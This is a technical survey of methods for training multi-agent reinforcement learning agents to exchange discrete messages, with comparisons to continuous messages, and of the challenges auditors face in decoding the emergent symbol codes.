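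Freed and colleagues prove that the reconstruction equals $z + e$, where $e$ is uniform noise between $-\delta/2$ and $+\delta/2$ that does not depend on $z$. A two-bit channel therefore behaves like one that carries a slightly noisy real number, and the derivative of $z + e$ with respect to $z$ is 1. The straight-through estimator also uses a derivative of 1, but only as an approximation, whereas here it is correct on average because raising $z$ by 0.01 raises the average reconstruction by 0.01.

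Real channels also corrupt messages, in ways a designer may not know. If a radio link flips 0s more often than 1s, for example, the error depends on the message, so the derivative of the channel is unknown. Freed and colleagues have the sender shuffle the symbols with a random permutation, which the receiver shares and reverses. A corrupted symbol is then equally likely to turn into any of the others. They also replace the range from 0 to 1 with a circle, so that the last interval lies next to the first and the reconstruction changes smoothly with $z$. Together these changes make the error independent of $z$ again, so the gradient stays unbiased even if the channel's noise is unknown.

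The table sets the methods side by side, with the first five applied to a single bit.

| Method | What the receiver gets in training | What the backward pass differentiates | What the agents send in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRU | $s(x+n)$, a noisy number between 0 and 1 | $s(x+n)$ | The bit $H(x)$ |
| Straight-through estimator | The bit $H(x)$ | $x$, with derivative 1 | The bit $H(x)$ |
| Gumbel-softmax | $s((x+\ell)/\tau)$, a noisy number between 0 and 1 | $s((x+\ell)/\tau)$ | The random bit $H(x+\ell)$ |
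| ST-DRU | The noisy bit $H(x+n)$ | $s(x+n)$ | The bit $H(x)$ |
| ST-GS | The random bit $H(x+\ell)$ | $s((x+\ell)/\tau)$ | The random bit $H(x+\ell)$ |
| Randomised encoding | $z+e$, rebuilt from a symbol | $z+e$, with derivative 1 | The symbol $m$, from which the receiver rebuilds $z+e$ |

Every method in the table passes a gradient from the receiver to the sender, but none gives a symbol a human meaning. The meaning of a 1 depends on the training run. Learning a codebook whose entries people can name requires additional data or an additional training objective.

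### Five methods on the same tasks

Vanneste and colleagues compared the first five methods by training DIAL agents with each of them, five times per task. They used the same network design and settings throughout because their search had found that the best settings did not depend on the method. In the first group of tasks, every agent receives a number, broadcasts one message, and then decides whether all the agents received the same number, which happens half the time. The team earns one point for each correct answer.

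In the hardest version, five agents receive numbers from 256 possible values, so each message needs eight bits. The straight-through estimator came close to the maximum score of 5 after about 5,000 training iterations. The other methods only started to improve at about 15,000 and took more than 60,000 to reach their best scores. Vanneste and colleagues also found that the average size of the sender's outputs stayed below 0.5 with the straight-through estimator but had to climb to about 2 with the other methods, whose scores started to rise when the outputs did. Less noise and a steeper sigmoid would shorten the delay, but in the limit the sigmoid becomes a threshold again, with no usable gradient.

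The straight-through estimator did much worse in a task with transmission errors. Ten agents received one of two numbers, and half of the messages had one random bit flipped. Three bits are enough to correct these errors, because if the agents send 000 for one number and 111 for the other, a message with one wrong bit is still closer to the original. Agents trained with the other four methods found codes that survived most or all of the errors. The straight-through agents sent the same message for both numbers and scored 5.1 out of 10, about the same as guessing. Vanneste and colleagues suspect that the noise in the other methods helps agents try different messages, though they did not test this separately.

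The remaining tasks are versions of the landmark task, in which a speaker has to tell a listener where to go. The table gives the average score over the last tenth of training.

| Task | DRU | Straight-through | Gumbel-softmax | ST-DRU | ST-GS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 values (maximum 5) | 4.60 | 4.97 | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| Bit errors (maximum 10) | 9.90 | 5.14 | 9.89 | 9.91 | 9.84 |
| Speaker and listener, Q-learning | −22.3 | −32.2 | −21.5 | −30.0 | −24.2 |
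| Speaker and listener, central critic | −13.1 | −23.5 | −14.1 | −13.3 | −15.2 |
| One speaker, several listeners, central critic | −29.3 | −26.8 | −19.6 | −19.5 | −26.8 |

Vanneste and colleagues conclude that ST-DRU is the best general choice because it is the only method that does not fail in any environment. This holds for the versions with a central critic, which they introduced because Q-learning was struggling. With Q-learning, ST-DRU scored −30.0 in the speaker–listener task, much closer to the straight-through estimator's −32.2 than to the DRU's −22.3. In the last row, where agents can reach about −30 without communicating, the DRU's messages were on average almost useless. Results also varied widely between runs. In the landmark tasks, the standard deviations range from about 3 to 15 points, and some methods succeeded in certain runs and failed completely in others.

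The ranking has also changed as the researchers added tasks. In an earlier version of the study, *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2022) found that the DRU, ST-DRU and ST-GS were about equally consistent and that no method was best on every task. A designer with a new task would be wise to try more than one method, which adds to the tuning. Neither study trained agents with continuous messages on the same tasks, so the results compare the discretization methods with each other but don't measure how much performance agents lose by using discrete messages.

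### The price against continuous messages

Other studies do compare discrete messages with continuous ones, and in most of them the performance lost by using discrete messages depends on how many different messages the agents can send. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, compared vectors of real numbers with strings of bits and with single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. They varied the size of the messages and trained each version five times.

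In the lever game, in which five agents have to pull different levers, continuous messages did best, and their length made little difference. Strings of 32 bits were the best discrete format. In a pursuit game, four predators can see prey but not one another, and they lose points if one of them tries to catch prey alone. Continuous messages tied with strings of 32 bits for the best results, and every discrete format did far better than no communication. The best discrete format in both games therefore allows $2^{32}$, or about four billion, possible messages. Li and colleagues note that this is far more than people can learn, since a native English speaker knows about 20,000 words. Single symbols from a small vocabulary did somewhat worse, but the vocabulary was small enough for people to learn.

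A larger vocabulary can hurt performance. In the third task, three simulated two-legged robots carry a package together. Single symbols from a vocabulary of 32 did about as well as continuous messages, while bit strings did worse, and their performance fell as they got longer. With 256 symbols, the team scored below a team that could not communicate. Among continuous messages, vectors of four numbers performed poorly and vectors of 16 did best. Li and colleagues also had the agents weight all incoming messages equally instead of learning which ones to attend to. This hurt agents using discrete messages much more than those using continuous ones, so discrete messages may depend more on the rest of the design.

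Li and colleagues used none of the estimators in the table above, so their results do not measure those estimators' drawbacks. Their sender picks the highest-scoring symbol, which blocks the gradient at that point. To compensate, each agent's action network receives the scores from which its message was chosen. The scores are therefore trained on what helps the sender act, and the receiver's error reaches the sender only through the attention weights. The messages also predicted the sender's next action, but the same scores feed both, so this is weak evidence of communication, as in the matrix games of Lowe and colleagues.

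*Emergent Quantized Communication* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2022) found almost no loss of performance from discrete messages in a setting without reinforcement learning. It used referential games, in which a sender describes a target and a receiver must pick it out from a set of candidates. The targets were photographs, customers' questions to a bank, or artificial objects with four attributes. In another game, the receiver had to identify a question's category. The correct answer is known in training, so the receiver's error is a standard classification error and no agent has to explore.

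Carmeli and colleagues train agents with continuous messages, and in use the sender rounds each number to the nearest of a few evenly spaced levels. An alphabet of $v$ levels and a message of $d$ numbers give $v^d$ possible messages, so a designer can make up for a smaller alphabet with a longer message. Accuracy after rounding was essentially the same as with continuous messages, and even two levels did almost as well if the message was long enough. They also tried rounding during training with the straight-through estimator. Gumbel-softmax did far worse in every game, although they searched extensively for its best alphabet size and message length and tuned their own method only a little.

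One likely reason rounding worked without the noise that DIAL needed is that the messages had spare capacity. Identifying the 10,000 artificial objects takes only 14 bits, so a long binary message can do it without packing several bits into one number. This fits the finding by Foerster and colleagues that little noise is enough when sending more information brings no gain. *CtD* (2026), a later paper on referential games, still uses continuous messages as an upper bound on accuracy, because they are easy to train but cannot develop into a discrete language.

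Freed and colleagues compared randomised encoding with continuous messages in two reinforcement learning tasks, each with two agents on a 10 by 10 grid. In the first, each agent sees the other's goal but not its own. Agents that exchanged 40 bits per step learned almost as fast as agents that exchanged ten real numbers, and much faster than agents that learned from reward which bits to send. Final scores were comparable to those with continuous messages when messages had 20 bits or more. Scores were slightly lower with 10 bits and even with 5, which is fewer than the 6.6 bits needed to specify one of 100 cells. They were far lower with 2 bits.

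In the second task, the agents search for their goals and see a goal only from up close. The discrete agents got stuck in a poor strategy that the continuous agents escaped. Freed and colleagues think that 16 levels per number may have been too coarse and added too much noise, but they did not test a finer grid with the same number of bits.

Bit errors made learning harder. In the first task, the channel flipped 10% of 0s and 5% of 1s. Agents with randomised encoding and shuffled symbols learned more slowly and finished with lower scores than on an error-free channel, while agents that learned bits from reward failed completely. In the search task, both kinds of agent struggled even at error rates of only 2% and 1%. An unbiased gradient therefore does not guarantee stable learning if the messages are unreliable.

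### Learning how many bits to send

Continuous messages usually consist of 32-bit numbers, so comparing scores alone ignores a large difference in bandwidth. Freed's (2020) thesis, *Discrete Communication Learning via Backpropagation on Bandwidth-Limited Communication Networks*, reports that a version of randomised encoding with a penalty on long messages reached comparable accuracy on a supervised task with up to 34 times fewer bits.

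Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Say and How Precisely*, extended this approach, which they call differentiable discrete communication learning, to outputs of any size and sign. Symbols near zero get short codes, symbols far from zero get long ones, and the symbol 0 means that the agent sends nothing. The number of bits is not differentiable, so they penalise an upper bound on its average:

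$$\text{cost} = \log_2\!\left(\frac{2|z|}{\delta} + 1\right).$$

An output of zero counts as 0 bits, an output of $\delta$ as 1.6 bits and an output of $10\delta$ as 4.4 bits. Training subtracts this number, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the reward. The sender therefore learns to use small outputs in most situations and large ones only when the extra precision is worth the larger penalty.

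In a simple test on an 8-by-8 grid, a speaker tells a listener which of six goals to reach. Messages for the most common goal, which came up in 51.5% of episodes, averaged 0.25 bits, while those for the rarest, at 0.3%, averaged almost 16. The listener always reached the goal, but messages averaged 4.75 bits overall, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.81 and the three bits needed to number the six goals. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the excess to the approximate penalty on message length, the link between an output's size and its penalty, and the small number of episodes in which the agents saw the rarest goal (52, against more than 25,000 for the most common).

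The weight $\lambda$ needs tuning, since too high a penalty removes information that the receiver needs. It is unclear where this begins, because the paper gives the success rate at $\lambda = 0.008$ as 100% in a caption but 55% in the text. At $\lambda = 0.004$, the agents succeeded every time.

On larger tasks, Kapoor and colleagues added their method to four existing systems, including IC3Net, TarMAC and MAGIC. They compared each with its original version and with versions that used the straight-through estimator to round messages to a fixed number of bits. The tasks were traffic junctions with up to 20 cars, pursuit games with up to ten predators, and simulated football. They report that their method cut bandwidth by one to five orders of magnitude, mostly without lowering the success rate and sometimes raising it. In the hard pursuit game, MAGIC's success rate was more than 155% higher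 with learned precision than with fixed rounding. Fixed rounding was competitive in a few cases, such as TarMAC at the hard junction.

The largest gain was for IC3Net in a football drill with three attackers against one defender, where the success rate rose by 467%. The original system rarely succeeded, since a rate that grows 5.7-fold without exceeding 100% must start below 18%. Each version was run five times, and the confidence intervals on the hardest tasks are wide. The gains in score may therefore be unreliable, but the bandwidth savings are large enough to be convincing despite these problems.

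### Decoding a log of symbols

Discrete messages are easy to log and count, but an auditor still has to find out what each symbol stands for. This can be fairly simple for a small vocabulary. Li and colleagues recorded what their predators observed and which of 16 messages they sent, then plotted the observations on a two-dimensional map with similar ones close together. Observations in the same cluster tended to go with the same message. A person then chose one predator's messages by finding its current observation on the map and sending the most common message nearby. The team scored a little lower than when the agent chose its own messages, but higher than with random ones. The test covered only 20 episodes with a human. It shows that a person can send plausible messages using a map, which is easier than working out what a message means to the receiving agent.

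Learned precision complicates auditing because sending nothing also conveys information. Kapoor and colleagues' speaker used a quarter of a bit on average for the most common goal, so it usually sent nothing. A log of only the messages sent would usually omit the instruction that the listener followed most often. The auditor needs an entry for every step, including those with no message.

Randomised encoding also makes the meaning of a symbol depend on the shared random numbers. In the basic version the effect is small, because an auditor who does not know $\varepsilon$ can still use the centre of the interval, which is always within $\delta$ of the sender's output. With shuffled symbols, the same symbol can stand for a different interval each time. Freed and colleagues describe this as a simple form of encryption that conceals the message from the environment, but it equally conceals the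 message from anyone who reads the log without the permutations. Agents that use this method can be audited only if their operator stores the random seeds with the messages.

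## Whether symbols invented by agents can be read

An operator can store every symbol that two agents exchange without knowing what the symbols mean. To find out, an auditor has to match the symbols with the situations in which the agents sent them. This worked for two of the tasks on which DIAL learned a code.

### Two codes that people worked out

Foerster and colleagues ran the trained agents for 1,000 episodes of the light-switch riddle with three prisoners and condensed their behaviour into a decision tree, which matches an optimal strategy. From the third day on, the prisoner in the room needs to know only whether one or two different prisoners have been there before, because if all three had, the last of them would already have announced it. One position of the switch stands for one earlier visitor and the other for two, so a first-time visitor who finds it in the position for two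 can safely announce that all three have been there. For the digit game, 1,000 episodes gave about 100 examples of each digit per agent, enough to fill in a table of ten digits by four steps.

Both reconstructions depended on a small code and a known list of situations. A game with three prisoners lasts at most six days. If a prisoner's behaviour depends only on the day, the position of the switch and whether that prisoner has been in the room before, there are at most 24 cases to observe. The rules of the riddle also show which facts could matter.

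Larger tasks usually lack both advantages. If messages were 32-bit strings, most would never recur in a log. If the agents see photographs or a football pitch, the auditor has to guess which features to tabulate. Lowe and colleagues observe that papers on such games simply show some messages and inputs that often occur together. Readers can't tell how much of the code these examples represent.

### Restricting vocabulary and memory

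Agents may invent a code that is hard to interpret even in a small world where every situation can be listed. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, used a world of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four styles and four shapes. The answerer sees an object, and the questioner, who cannot see it, has to name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. Each agent sends one symbol in each of two rounds, after which the questioner guesses. Each agent earns 1 if both attributes are right and −10 otherwise. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and were tested on the rest.

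| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers round one | Both attributes right, training objects | Both right, new objects | At least one right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

When the questioner and answerer each had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. For example, both (14, 31) and (40, 1) meant a filled red triangle. An auditor could list these pairs, but the list would not help interpret messages about objects missing from it, and the agents had no agreed code for those objects either.

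The questioner had three symbols and the answerer had 12, enough for each of the three attributes and each of their 12 values to have its own symbol, but the agents didn't use them that way. The questioner used its first symbol to stand for a pair of attributes in either order, and used its second inconsistently. The answerer combined the two symbols it sent to identify one of the 16 possible pairs of values, so its second symbol had no meaning of its own.

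In Kottur and colleagues' experiments, the agents developed a readable code only when the answerer had four symbols and could not remember the first round. The questioner then used X to ask for colour, Y for shape and Z for style. The answer 1 meant blue after X and triangle after Y, so a log of the answers is readable only alongside the questions. The restrictions did not reduce accuracy on the training objects, and accuracy on new objects was nearly three times as high as with the largest vocabulary. However, the test set held only about 13 objects, a fifth of the 64. Kottur and colleagues also cut the vocabulary and removed the memory in the same step, so their results don't show which change mattered more. The designer also had to know in advance how many attributes and values the world contained.

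### Agreement without human concepts

It is less obvious what a symbol could refer to when agents see photographs. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied a game in which a sender and a receiver see two pictures of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knows which is the target and sends one of 100 symbols, and the receiver has to pick the target. In one version, both agents see the same two pictures. In the other, they see different pictures of the same two things, which should encourage symbols that mean "beaver" rather than something about one image.

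The researchers measured how similarly each agent's network represented every pair of test images, then correlated these similarities between networks. When both agents saw the same pictures and learned to communicate, the correlation was 0.98 between sender and receiver, but only 0.33 between either agent and the original image features, which came from a network trained to recognise objects. The agents' representations had come to match each other but had lost much of the similarity between pictures of the same kind of object. Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original features and −0.27 in the sender's, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

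Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random noise. Agents trained on identical pictures still identified the target 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Those trained on different pictures identified it 87% of the time, better than the 83% they scored on the game they had been trained for. Noise has no categories such as "beaver", so the agents can't have been relying on them. When the researchers swapped the target within a pair of noise images, the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of cases. This suggests that the sender compares the two images and that a symbol means something like "the one with more of this property". If so, a log that records only the target and the symbol omits the other image, which is needed to interpret the symbol.

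The version designed to encourage concepts was also much harder to learn. Only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded, compared with 96 when both agents saw the same pictures. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) argues that such results are unsurprising, because agents can win these games by computing a kind of fingerprint of low-level image content, perhaps even of the pixels.

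### Long messages and tangled ones

Someone trying to decipher an unknown language might start from the fact that common words tend to be short. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) found the reverse in a code invented by agents: the most frequent inputs got the longest messages, which were full of repeated symbols. A speaker received one of 1,000 inputs, the most common of which came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. It sent a message of up to 30 symbols, and a listener had to name the input. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, messages averaged 29.4 symbols when weighted by how often each input occurred. The shortest possible code would average 2.3, and common English words average 3.7 letters.

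Chaabouni and colleagues traced the agents' preference for long messages to the listener. Even before training, its network gave long messages more distinct internal representations, which made them easier to tell apart, while the speaker had no incentive to be brief. A penalty on length reduced the average to 7.2 and gave the most common inputs shorter messages, as in human languages. It also slowed learning and reduced the number of successful runs, which fell further with a higher penalty. The main experiments trained the speaker on reward and the listener by backpropagation, which had been faster and more stable in preliminary tests. The same preference appeared with Gumbel-softmax whenever training succeeded.

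A code is easier to read if it is compositional, meaning that each part of a message has its own meaning, as in "blue square". Many researchers expected agents to develop such codes because they make it possible to describe new combinations. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, tested this with a sender that described objects with two to four attributes and a receiver that had to reconstruct them. They measured whether each position in a message was informative about only one attribute:

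$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{I(s_j; a_1^j) - I(s_j; a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the message, $s_j$ is the symbol in position $j$, and $H(s_j)$ is its entropy, which measures how much the symbol varies. $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The symbol $s_j$ reveals the most about attribute $a_1^j$ and the second most about $a_2^j$. The score is 1 if the symbol in each position depends on only one attribute.

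Agents that had seen enough different objects could describe new combinations almost perfectly, but their accuracy had little relation to how compositional their codes were. Accuracy on new objects correlated significantly with any of three measures of compositionality in only four of 141 settings. In one setting, codes with over 98% accuracy on new objects had compositionality scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

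Chaabouni and colleagues examined a partly readable code with a score of 0.70. It used three symbols to describe two attributes, each with 100 possible values. They shuffled the symbols in some positions across messages, gave the altered messages to the trained receiver, and recorded how often it still got each attribute right.

| Positions left intact | First attribute right | Second attribute right | Both right |
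|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 68% | 0% |
| 3 | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 and 3 | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| 1 and 3 | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| 1 and 2 | 1% | 100% | 1% |

An auditor would soon notice that position 3 gives the first attribute and position 2 the second. Position 1 resolves cases that the other two leave ambiguous, and without it the receiver gets both attributes right only 61% of the time. By itself, though, position 1 carries almost no information, so an auditor could mistake it for noise.

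Chaabouni and colleagues found that compositional codes are easier to learn. When they froze the senders and trained new receivers, the correlation between compositionality score and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers of the original design and 0.35 for a different kind of network. They add that compositional codes are easier for people to read, citing their own difficulty with the tangled ones. But the task does not reliably lead agents to such codes, and their benefits may depend on what the agents have to do. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, found that on some tasks non-compositional languages are learned at least as fast as compositional ones and generalise at least as well.

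### A dictionary that fails on the next run

Suppose an auditor has overcome all these problems and has a complete dictionary for a trained pair of agents. The operator then retrains the agents from new random weights. In an example invented for illustration, a speaker sees which of four doors is open and sends one of four symbols, and a listener then walks to a door. The team earns 1 if that door is open.

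| Symbol | Meaning in run 1 | Meaning in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | North | North |
| B | East | South |
| C | South | West |
| D | West | East |

The reward depends only on whether the listener reaches the open door, so both codebooks earn the full reward every time, and small differences in the initial weights determine which one the agents learn. A total of 24 codebooks earn the full reward. Decoding a log from run 2 with the dictionary from run 1 gives the right door for A and the wrong one for the other three symbols. That is 25% accuracy, the same as guessing, and it is also the average over all 24 codebooks.

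If the doors are equally likely, the symbols have the same frequencies in both runs, so counting them does not reveal the change, and neither does the score. An auditor who checked only A would conclude that the old dictionary still worked. Building a new dictionary takes only a few labelled episodes here, but a large vocabulary would take more work, which would have to be repeated after every training run.

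Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* that each training run produces its own protocol. They trained agents on several picture games, using several random seeds for each, and translated the resulting codes into English. How well one code translated on a given set of images did not correlate with how well another did on the same images, even when both codes came from the same game with different seeds. This evidence is indirect, since it compares the quality of translations and not the meanings of individual symbols, but it agrees with the argument from symmetry. *Successful Misunderstandings: Learning to Coordinate Without Being Understood* (2025) examines the related question of whether agents that learned to communicate in separate environments share meanings.

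### Automatic dictionaries and translations

Since 2025, researchers have automated parts of the auditor's work, which makes it cheaper to start again after each run. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, introduced an algorithm called CSAR that builds a dictionary from a log in which each message is paired with its known meaning. It repeats four steps:

1. Count how often each string of symbols occurs together with each set of meanings.
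2. Select the pair with the highest mutual information and add it to the dictionary.
3. Remove that pair from the log wherever it occurs.
4. Repeat with what is left.

Suppose a log pairs the message "s" with a square, "st" with a square and a cross, and "ct" with a circle and a cross. Once the CSAR algorithm has matched "t" with the cross and removed both, the log pairs "s" with a square twice and "c" with a circle once. In a code that agents had invented, CSAR matched symbol 32 with "circle", the sequence 7, 7 with "not blue", and the sequence 3, 12, 3 with "blue or yellow".

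Nobody knows the true dictionary of an emergent code, so Boldt and Mortensen tested CSAR on artificial languages, where it did much better than the alternatives. Most of its errors were small, such as an entry with one symbol too many. It did worst with small logs, overlapping strings and non-compositional codes. CSAR also requires the auditor to break down the situations into separate meanings beforehand, which is the hard part with photographs. Its dictionary would have no entry for "the image with more of this property" unless someone had included that property.

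Levy and colleagues' translator turns agents' messages into English without needing messages paired with descriptions. Their agents had to pick out one picture from ten, using messages of six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. The translator starts from a language model pretrained on text, then learns from separate collections of agents' messages and English picture captions by translating back and forth between the symbols and English. Its translations scored 6.1 to 9.2 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of word overlap with human captions, compared with 0.07 for a baseline. They generally named the main object or theme but missed finer details.

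These translations are a guide to what a message might be about, but an auditor should not treat them as a record of its content. The system learned its English from captions, so it tends to produce a plausible caption even when the message contains little information. On another measure, which compares a translation directly with the image, the translations scored 0.18 to 0.19 and the baseline scored 0.15, a much smaller gap.

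Two papers from 2026 suggest that the problem remains open. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* presents an algorithm that extracts semantic rules from emergent protocols. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, a classifier trained to recover an agent's situation from its symbols was right 58% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 100% when the agents used a code designed by people. The 58% is a lower limit on what the symbols contain, since a stronger classifier might recover more. The same experiment found an efficiency penalty of about 50% for the designed code. An auditor who wants a perfectly decodable log may therefore have to accept a large loss of efficiency, although a better-designed code might reduce that loss.

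### Checking what the receiver does

CSAR and the classifier use logs of messages and situations, so they measure positive signalling, which does not show that the receiver uses the messages. In the matrix games of Lowe and colleagues, messages that the receiver largely ignored still predicted the sender's next action, even when the part of the network that produced them was never trained (a mutual information of 0.171, against 0.202 with training).

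To detect this, Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure called the causal influence of communication. It requires access to the agents, and for every test game it works as follows:

1. Draw a new game and give both agents their observations.
2. For each message the sender could send, calculate the probability that it would send it.
3. Give the receiver each of these messages in turn, keep everything else the same, and record the probability of each of its actions.
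4. Calculate the mutual information between the message and the receiver's action within this game.

The result is the average over 1,000 games. Step 4 looks at one game at a time, which matters because pooling games can hide the receiver's dependence on the message. Suppose the sender truthfully announces its next action, and the receiver's best reply is to copy that action in half of the games and do the opposite in the other half. A receiver that always replies correctly depends on the message in every game. But over all games together, each announcement precedes each reply equally often, so the mutual information between them is zero. An earlier measure, instantaneous coordination, pools the games and therefore does not detect this dependence.

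Mutual information should be 0 if the message has no effect, but Lowe and colleagues report minimum values of 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 for their three sizes of game. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages in those games, so they look like a constant offset. The informative figure is therefore the excess over the minimum. It was 0.022 in the smallest games, where a message could have contributed at most 0.69, and 0.000 in the largest.

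The measure also weights each message by how likely the sender is to send it. If the sender always sends the same message in a given situation, as a well-trained speaker does in the four-door example, the mutual information is zero, even if the receiver would react strongly to a different message. An auditor can avoid this problem by giving every message equal weight. The measure covers only the receiver's next action, so it misses later effects. Lowe and colleagues suggest following the receiver for longer and testing only a sample of messages to limit the computation.

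Even with equal weights, the measure cannot show that a dictionary is out of date, because messages influence the listener at the four doors equally strongly in both runs. The auditor can find the error only by sending B in run 2 and seeing the listener walk south when the dictionary predicts east.

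## Tying symbols to human concepts

An auditor who has built a dictionary for an emergent code may have to start again after the next training run. Several groups have therefore tried to give messages a human meaning while the agents are still learning them. Most of their methods add a second term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{ground}}.$$

The first term comes from the reward or the receiver's error. The second gets smaller as messages get closer to a reference, such as a class label, the sender's own view or an English sentence. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the reference counts.

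*Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a review, describes an early attempt that used labels. Researchers used the version of the referential game in which the two agents see different pictures of the same kind of thing. Purity, which measures how consistently a symbol goes with one human category, rose slightly, to 45%. To push the speaker further towards human categories, the researchers alternated the game with ordinary image classification.

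### Giving symbols a position

Networks usually represent a symbol as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1. Any two one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so the distance between them can't show whether two symbols have similar meanings. Distances can show this in a codebook, a list of vectors, one for each symbol, that the agents learn in training. In *vector quantisation*, the sender's network outputs a vector and the channel delivers the nearest codebook entry. If the entries are A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1) and the network outputs (0.8, 0.3), the receiver gets B, and designers can log the message as "B". Picking the nearest entry blocks the gradient, so designers usually apply the straight-through estimator and add loss terms that pull the network's output and the chosen entry towards each other.

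In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) tested a variant in which the sender picks an entry with Gumbel-softmax. They used versions of the landmark task, some with noise on the channel. With three landmarks and noisy messages of nine numbers, agents with learned entries had a median score of −124 over five runs, against −201 for one-hot messages. Three learned entries can move to corners of a nine-dimensional cube that are $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ apart, whereas one-hot vectors are always $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ apart, so noise confuses one-hot messages more often. With nine landmarks in three clusters, the entries for neighbouring landmarks moved close together. Noise then caused more mix-ups between neighbours, which did little harm, and fewer between clusters. Without noise, the two formats scored about the same (−65 and −66).

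When landmarks could appear anywhere, continuous messages scored −97.8, better than both discrete formats, which scored −113.6 with learned entries and −111.8 with one-hot vectors. Messages from a finite vocabulary can identify only regions of the map, and the listener walked to a limited set of places.

To tie symbols to human concepts, Tucker and colleagues used a game in which a listener has to choose between two photographs. They fixed each codebook entry at an embedding of the English name of a class, such as "truck". They also mixed 100 labelled examples into the training and added a loss equal to the squared distance between the agent's message and the correct embedding. They then asked people online to describe the photographs, embedded the descriptions and sent them to the listener as messages. The listener had never received such messages, but it chose the right picture 70% of the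 time, compared with 73% for agents trained with continuous messages and 50% for guessing. For classes left out of training, accuracy fell to 56%. A listener trained on one-hot vectors could not be tested this way, because a new description does not correspond to any of its symbols.

People also took the listener's role. Tucker and colleagues trained agents without guidance on meanings and plotted their ten codebook entries on a plane. They labelled eight in English and asked participants which of two pictures an unlabelled entry stood for. Participants were right 70% of the time. However, one picture always showed an animal and the other a vehicle, and the reward had encouraged the agents to keep these groups apart, so participants only had to see which group the entry was closer to. The test suggests that people can infer a symbol's coarse category from its position if its neighbours are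 already labelled.

### Utility, informativeness and complexity

Human languages also have to be economical. According to one theory in cognitive science, they evolve under pressure to convey as much as possible with as few distinctions as possible. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, turned this theory into a training objective, to be maximised:

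$$\lambda_U\, U(X, Y) \;-\; \lambda_I\, \mathbb{E}\big[d(X, \hat X)\big] \;-\; \lambda_C\, I(X, C).$$

$X$ is what the speaker sees, $C$ the message, $Y$ the listener's action and $\hat X$ a reconstruction of $X$ from the message alone. Each weight favours a different kind of code:

- $\lambda_U$ favours *utility*, the team's score. If it dominates, the agents learn whatever code suits the task, and the code may be useless for anything else.
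- $\lambda_I$ favours *informativeness*. The distance $d$ is the squared error of the reconstruction, so messages have to describe the speaker's input whether or not the task requires it.
- $\lambda_C$ penalises *complexity*, the mutual information between input and message. In a task with nine equally likely landmarks, a code with a symbol for each has a complexity of $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits. A code that names only one of three clusters has 1.6 bits. If $\lambda_C$ dominates, the speaker conveys nothing.

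To compute the complexity of a learned codebook, Tucker and colleagues add randomness to vector quantisation. The speaker's network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each coordinate, draws a random vector from that distribution, and sends the nearest codebook entry. The complexity then cannot exceed the average over inputs of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k \left( \mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_k^2 \right),$$

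which training can reduce by gradient descent. With a single coordinate, an input with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ adds nothing to the penalty. One with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ adds 2.3, or 3.3 bits, because a message that stands out from the others is more expensive.

In the landmark tasks, raising $\lambda_I$ sped up convergence for every message type tested, including continuous ones. Raising $\lambda_C$ made the codes simpler and lowered the reward. At equal complexity, the new method, VQ-VIB, scored higher than the other discrete formats.

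Tucker and colleagues also compared the codes with human languages. Their agents played a game in which the listener had to tell a target colour from another. As the penalty on complexity grew, the agents used fewer symbols, and categories such as yellow and orange merged. The further apart two colours were, the further apart their symbols tended to be ($r^2 = 0.97$, against 0.76 for one-hot messages). For each of 110 languages in a survey of colour names, the researchers looked for the agents whose categories matched best. They could produce similar categories for all the languages only by varying the complexity penalty.

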